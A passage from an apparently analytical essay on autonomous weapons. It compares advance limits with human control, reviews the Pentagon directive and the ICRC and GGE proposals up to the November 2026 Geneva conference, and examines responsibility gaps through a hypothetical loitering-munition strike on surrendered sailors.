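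Finally, consent justifies much of what doctors do under a directive, because patients are deciding about their own bodies. A commander makes decisions about other people's lives, and the people near a target haven't consented. Devitt uses medicine mainly to show that people can make responsible decisions ahead of time, and the comparison works for this limited purpose. It doesn't show that an advance decision is good enough when a later one is possible.

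### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) develop the same idea from military practice in *Meaningful Human Command*. They think the usual demand for "meaningful human control" assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people manage them in detail. They would replace it with something closer to mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets the acceptable risk and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve that purpose.

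Armies have long used mission command to deal with lost contact, and it often works because subordinates understand the purpose of their orders. A lieutenant ordered to destroy trucks on the supply road who found them full of villagers would know that the commander wouldn't want them destroyed, even if the order didn't mention evacuations. The lieutenant's judgement covers cases that written limits miss.

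It is doubtful whether a machine can do the same. Hepworth and colleagues compare machines with the principles of mission command, which include mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative, and find that machines meet several of them in some contexts but not in others. They also list monitoring the situation and the mission's progress as one of the four functions of mission command. A commander who cannot contact the weapon can't do this, so even on their account good instructions are not a full substitute for contact.

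Giving weapons more initiative would also make them less predictable, and predictability is one reason for having limits. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS, the expert group in Geneva, asked states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. This restriction would rightly stop a weapon from extending its search to a neighbouring valley. Depending on how one reads "mission parameters", it might also stop the weapon from holding back for reasons not set in advance. A sensible rule would let a weapon become more cautious without human intervention, but not less cautious.

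### Current rules and proposals

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is the best-known national policy on autonomous weapons. Hepworth and colleagues (2026) describe its 2023 version as the source of the most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon. The 2012 version, described earlier, covered the timeframe of an attack, and the 2023 revision added the geographic area and other operational constraints. A weapon that cannot keep to these limits must still end the attack or ask its operator for more input.

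A weapon with no link can only end the attack, which is a sensible default. It can easily detect that it has passed a time limit or a line on a map, but not that the commander's intention has changed since launch, or that the commander would have objected to something no limit covers.

The ICRC and the Geneva experts have proposed more detailed limits, although their texts are proposals and the directive is policy in force.

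| Limit | Pentagon directive (2023) | ICRC proposals | GGE on LAWS draft (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Fits the commander's and operator's intentions | Limited duration | Limited duration |
| Area | Fits the commander's and operator's intentions | Limited geographical scope | A defined perimeter |
| Targets | No general restriction | Only objects that are military by nature, and never people | Limited types, and only "military objects" |
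| Number of strikes | No separate limit | Limited scale | Limited number of engagements |
| Stopping | End the attack or obtain operator input if the weapon cannot keep to its limits | Supervision and timely deactivation, as far as feasible | Timely deactivation, a mechanism that stops the weapon by itself, or both |

None of these texts gives a number of hours, square kilometres or strikes. The mine treaties do give numbers, which makes it easier to tell whether a navy has complied. Without them, a force could describe a six-week patrol as limited in duration. The Geneva draft also said only that states "should" take these measures.

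The experts continued to revise their text in 2026. Their 5 June version called for human judgement and control, but not constant direct control, and described the weapons as including "functionally integrated technological components". The July draft no longer contained the restriction on targets. In its working paper, the ICRC criticises this removal, saying that, together with the lack of any ban on targeting people, it significantly undermines the text. The ICRC still considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, partly because it prohibited the use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

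The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The report now describes a lethal autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this may cover a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and a third component attacks. The combination may change during the operation, and it may not be possible to say in advance which components it will include.

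Limits set before launch can fail when weapons share targets. If a drone with a one-hour limit finds a truck just before its time runs out, it could pass the location to another drone that took off 40 minutes after it did. Each drone would stay within its own limit, but the attack would continue past the hour that the first drone's users had considered. Limits on time, area or number of strikes would therefore have to apply to the network as well as to each weapon in it.

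### The Geneva conference of November 2026

On 25 August 2026, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly urged countries to adopt bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). In their appeal, quoted in the ICRC's working paper, they called the November review conference "the clearest path available" towards negotiating a binding treaty. By early September, more than 70 states supported the experts' work as a basis for negotiations, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reported.

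The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Its decisions require consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the countries that opposed a treaty mandate, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Delegates instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

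The opponents want different things. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia argues that the law of war already covers these weapons, and has said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the expert group that references to human control and judgement create no new legal standards, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. JURIST reports that campaigners counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

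Opponents can reasonably argue that no single fixed time limit suits both warships and trucks, whereas existing law lets commanders take such differences into account. A time limit may also be just a software setting, which an army could change in minutes once inspectors had left. States that kept to the limit would then be at a disadvantage against states that only pretended to.

The first objection supports setting several limits rather than none, and states have already accepted different rules for drifting and anchored mines. Relying on existing law alone also leaves commanders without an agreed answer on how long an assessment made at launch remains valid.

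Cheating is harder to prevent. States could learn something from wreckage, as Ukrainian investigators did when they read unencrypted data on the computer of a Russian Molniya drone, but an army that wanted to hide a longer time limit could encrypt its drones' data. Physical limits are easier to check because an inspector can measure a battery or fuel tank and calculate the longest possible flight, but the inspector can't tell from this whether the weapon will stop attacking before the power or fuel runs out.

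## Who is responsible for a strike that nobody could stop?

A weapon may strike someone it should have spared when nobody can stop it, even if people limited it carefully before launch. In a hypothetical case, a major launches a loitering munition at noon to search 300 square kilometres of sea for enemy patrol boats until 18:00. The munition is set to continue its mission if it loses contact. At 15:00 the major's watch ends and a captain takes over. At 15:40 the crew of a patrol boat surrenders by radio to a frigate on the major's side, which is still an hour away. At 15:50 the munition loses contact. The captain learns of the surrender at 15:55 and sends an abort command, but the munition does not receive it. At 16:10 it hits the boat and kills six sailors.

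Nobody had a reason to abort and the means to do it at the same time. The link worked between 15:40 and 15:50, but the captain didn't learn of the surrender until after the link had failed.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises if a machine does something terrible and nobody can justly be blamed for it. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) gave the best-known argument that autonomous weapons create such a gap. He starts from the premise that fighting a war justly requires someone to be answerable for each death. He thinks we owe enemies at least this much respect, and that their grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why.

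Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does this for its own reasons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers may have warned the buyers that this could happen, and could neither predict nor control what a machine that learns from experience would do. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander ordered the aircraft into battle, but the more it chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

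He compares these machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible themselves.

The munition that hit the patrol boat is much simpler. It matched a boat to a target profile and had no software that could detect a surrender, so it did not decide to kill people who had surrendered. Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons are like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts the risk that a shell will go astray and is responsible if it does. On Sparrow's account, then, the major can be held responsible for this strike. Holding the major responsible may still be unfair in the way that worries Sparrow, because the major could do nothing about the surrender when it happened. Bellaby (2021) argues in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that people stay fully responsible for what an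 autonomous weapon does even though they can't intervene in its decisions, and he considers this a reason against using such weapons.

Leveringhaus thinks the idea of a responsibility gap too easily excuses the people who launch these weapons. They can't know exactly what an unpredictable weapon will do, but they launch it knowing that it may do something unforeseen. They are therefore responsible for the risk they impose on everyone in the area. The major could not have known that the munition would hit this boat at 16:10, but did know that crews sometimes surrender and that radio links sometimes fail. Whether the major did wrong depends on whether imposing that risk was reasonable.

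*The Start Button Problem* (2025) similarly argues that a commander who could choose whether to activate the weapon had enough control to deserve blame. This conclusion is premature because philosophers usually require knowledge as well as control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The major pressed the button freely, but we also need to ask what the major knew, or should have known, about what might follow.

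Leveringhaus also questions Sparrow's starting point. On one view of killing in war, an attack is permissible because the target poses a threat, whether or not anyone can be held responsible for the attack. This reply doesn't apply to the patrol boat, because its sailors have surrendered and are no longer legitimate targets.

Answering for a risk may also be different from answering for six deaths. Suppose another major launches an identical munition with the same settings. It also loses contact, but it finds no boats and falls into the sea. Both majors took the same risk, but only the first killed anyone. *Moral luck* (Nelkin, 2025) defines moral luck as correctly judging someone partly for things beyond their control. Some philosophers reject this idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Michael Zimmerman denies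 that the consequences of a wrong decision add to the blame for making it. If he is right, the two majors are equally to blame or equally innocent, and a navy that investigates only the launches that end badly will miss officers who took the same risk but harmed nobody.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but could have chosen not to drive. Tracing means blaming someone for a loss of control because of the earlier choice that caused it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, use tracing to argue that responsibility gaps don't exist. In their view, either the harm was an accident for which nobody deserves blame, or somebody is indirectly to blame, perhaps an engineer or a safety officer far from the scene. They think the real problem is that people release machines without enough control over them, which people have a duty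 to correct.

This fits the patrol boat better than Sparrow's argument does, because it focuses on what people decided at noon and earlier. But if nobody was to blame, that will hardly comfort the sailors' families. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody answerable. Perhaps one such death is bad luck, but if the munition kills surrendered crews in the same way ten times, somebody has decided to keep using it.

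Tracing works only if the earlier choice was wrong and the person was in a position to see where it might lead. Philosophers disagree about what the second condition requires, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*. Some say the person must have foreseen the harm, while others say it is enough that they reasonably could have. Some say the person must foresee the specific harm, and others only harm of that general type. A pilot who skips part of a pre-flight checklist may not think of a crash, but would name it as a risk if asked. Similarly, the major may not have thought about surrenders at noon.

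Suppose the munition lost contact because the enemy used a kind of jammer that nobody knew existed. The major could not have foreseen the jammer, but could have foreseen that contact might fail somehow, because the munition has a lost-link rule for that situation. The major only had to decide whether the munition should keep attacking if it lost contact, which didn't require predicting the cause or likelihood of a failure. The rule matters only when contact fails, so a bad rule is just as bad a choice if contact fails once in 10,000 flights as if it fails once in ten, although it does less harm overall. If continuing was the wrong rule for these waters, tracing still leads to the major, or to whoever set the rule.

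Tracing fails in a different version of the case. The major sets the munition to fly home if it loses contact, but a hidden fault that no reasonable test would have found cuts the link and disables that setting. Nobody made a wrong choice, so the deaths cannot be traced to one.

Tracing can also apply to what the captain did not know. The philosopher Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves someone ignorant later. The captain had 15 minutes to ask the frigate to tell the crew to abandon the boat. Suppose the captain didn't ask because the major's handover notes left out the lost-link rule and the captain assumed the munition was flying home. The captain's mistake would then trace back to the major's notes. If the notes were complete and the captain didn't read them, it would trace back to the captain.

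### Bad luck, negligence and design

What each person has to explain depends on why the munition couldn't receive the command. In the table, "bad luck" means a well-tested link failed despite sensible precautions. "Negligence" means the captain skipped a battery check and the drone relaying the signal had to land. "Design" means the munition never had a receiver. A person who has to answer for something owes an explanation, which may be a good one.

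| | Bad luck | Negligence | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Whether the launch and the lost-link rule were reasonable | The same, and whether the handover was adequate | Whether to use this weapon here at all |
| Captain | Whether they tried to abort and to warn the boat | The skipped check, and any failure to warn the boat | Whether they tried to warn the boat |
| Designers | Whether they tested the link and reported its failure rate honestly | Whether the system gave a clear low-battery warning | Leaving out the receiver, if that was their decision |
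| State | Investigation and compensation | Training and staffing, as well as compensation | Ordering or buying the weapon, as well as compensation |

Skipping the check makes the captain blameworthy for the deaths only if doing it would have prevented them. If the relay drone had stayed up, the 15:55 abort command would have arrived 15 minutes before the strike. But if an enemy jammer would have blocked the command anyway, the captain's carelessness did not cause the deaths.

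Sparrow points out that the people who send a weapon into battle take on the risk of its known limitations. Designers can therefore pass on some of their responsibility by telling the navy, for example, that the link fails on one flight in 20, but they keep that responsibility if they hide the figure.

The captain is the most exposed to blame, as the last person to touch the controls. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest operator can absorb the blame for failures that a whole system of people and machines produced. This is especially unfair if the munition had no receiver, because the captain was then supervising a weapon that could not receive commands from anyone.

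In *Towards Responsible Autonomy*, Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal (2019) advised the Dutch army to build a culture in which everyone involved in a system, from design to use, shares accountability. This would protect the captain, but unless each person's share is clear, everyone can blame somebody else.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest instead that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance. An admiral might agree to answer for every strike these munitions make. The families would then know who to hold responsible, and the admiral would have a strong incentive to ask why the munitions have no receivers. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make the admiral guilty of skipping a battery check, so the navy would still have to find out who did what.

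### When is it reckless to do without an abort function?

A person is negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, and reckless if they knowingly take a risk without a good enough reason. Buying or launching a weapon without an abort function is usually a deliberate choice, so if it is wrong, it is more likely to be reckless than negligent.

Leveringhaus thinks that launching an inherently unpredictable weapon is reckless, with few exceptions, such as in extremely remote places. He worries, for example, that an autonomous submarine could mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel. But his argument is about unpredictability, and a launch is not reckless just because the weapon has no receiver for an abort command, since artillery shells don't have one either.

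The reason for leaving the receiver out matters more. Suppose each flight has a 2% chance of killing a boat's six crew members after they have surrendered, for an average of 0.12 wrongful deaths per flight. A receiver would cost $200 per munition and let people prevent half of these deaths, which comes to about $3,300 per life saved. A navy that knew these figures and left the receiver out to save money would be reckless.

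Stealth is a better excuse, but it rarely justifies the lack of a receiver, because receiving a signal doesn't reveal the weapon's position. The exception is a submarine that would have to rise to receive a message. Secrecy may justify staying out of contact when it hides the weapon from enemy sonar, but not when it is meant to avoid questions at home. Leveringhaus warns that stealthy autonomous weapons would suit covert operations with little public scrutiny.

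Enemy jamming excuses the captain, who tried to abort and couldn't get through. It is a weaker excuse for the major if the jamming was predictable. If half of all flights along that coast lose contact, the major couldn't reasonably count on being able to abort, and should have judged the launch as if there might be no way to call it off.

The enemy's jamming may also have contributed to the deaths of its own sailors by blocking the command that would have saved them. But jamming an incoming weapon is an ordinary defence that an attacker should expect, so it doesn't shift the blame to the enemy unless the jammer's operators knew they were blocking an abort command.

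### How much does a supervisor with a veto contribute?

Suppose now that the link works all day and the captain can veto each strike. This may still give the captain very little influence over what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure it. In their example of an autonomous weapon, the human share of responsibility is

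Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Y* is the machine's classification of an object as a target or not, and *Z* is whether the weapon attacks it. The entropy *H*(*Z*) measures how uncertain the outcome is, and *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the machine's classification. The human share is 0 if the classification always determines the outcome, and 1 if knowing the classification doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all.

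Suppose the machine classifies half of all objects as targets, and the captain reverses 5% of its classifications in each direction. The captain's share is then about 29%. If the captain reverses only 1%, it is about 8%.

Douer and Meyer used a model to calculate the share of responsibility held by a rational supervisor who knows how reliable the machine is and has some independent information. When the machine is more than twice as good as the supervisor at telling targets from other objects, the supervisor's share falls below 20%. When it is three times as good, the share is below 10%, provided that the supervisor and the designers weigh mistakes similarly. If they weigh them very differently, the supervisor overrules the machine more often and the share rises to 40–50%. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes experiments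 in which the model's predictions correlated strongly with people's actual contributions and with how responsible they felt.

The model leaves out time, so it can assign the same share of responsibility to a supervisor who must approve each strike and one who can only veto it. This is a serious limitation for weapons that strike after a delay, because a supervisor may be too slow to veto the strike or have no link to the weapon. Douer and Meyer (2023) extended the approach to single past events in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. They set the human contribution at zero if the machine alone dictated the action, so by this standard the captain contributed nothing to the strike on the patrol boat. When a human chose the action, they also measured how reasonable the choice was given what the person knew at the time. This measure is closer to blame and suits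 the major's decision to launch.

A supervisor's causal share in an outcome doesn't determine how much blame they deserve. A supervisor who falls asleep and never vetoes anything has a share of zero, but deserves blame for falling asleep. Nor is a share of 100% evidence of good supervision, since a supervisor could get it by ignoring the machine and tossing a coin. A low share shows that the veto was changing little, but doesn't prove that the supervisor is innocent. An inquiry should then ask whether the supervisor was careless, or whether the machine's superiority or the design of the system left them little to contribute. Douer and Meyer warn that if the system was the reason, calling the supervisor responsible may expose them to unjustified legal liability and lead them to blame themselves for harm they hardly caused.

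### Criminal liability and compensation

Moral blame is not enough for a criminal conviction. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack a person "in the knowledge" that they are *hors de combat*. The major didn't know this about the sailors at noon, and the captain tried to stop the attack after learning of it, so probably neither committed this crime. A captain who heard about the surrender at 15:45, while the link still worked, and deliberately let the attack continue would face much greater legal risk.

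Commanders can also be criminally liable for their forces' crimes under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures. But a munition cannot form criminal intent, so the major may have no subordinate's crime to answer for. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for autonomous cyber weapons. It adds that the time between authorizing an attack and its execution lets a commander deny knowing what the system would do. It also notes that in the *Blaškić* case the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, applying its own statute, required a commander to have actual information about offences, not just knowledge of some risk. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is broader, but it is unclear whether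 knowing a weapon's general capabilities would meet it.

Holding the state responsible is easier. Armed forces are organs of the state, so what they do counts as the state's conduct, whoever or whatever carried out the strike. That attribution doesn't prove the state broke a rule, because everyone involved may have taken all feasible precautions. Malik and colleagues mention a proposal by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof for "war torts", which would deal with harm from autonomous weapons through state responsibility instead of individual guilt.

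A state can also pay compensation without waiting for a court. Leveringhaus notes that the United States paid the families of Afghan civilians killed by Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who had left his base without permission and acted outside the chain of command. Since a state can compensate families for killings that nobody ordered, it can also do so for six deaths caused by a munition that its own officer launched.
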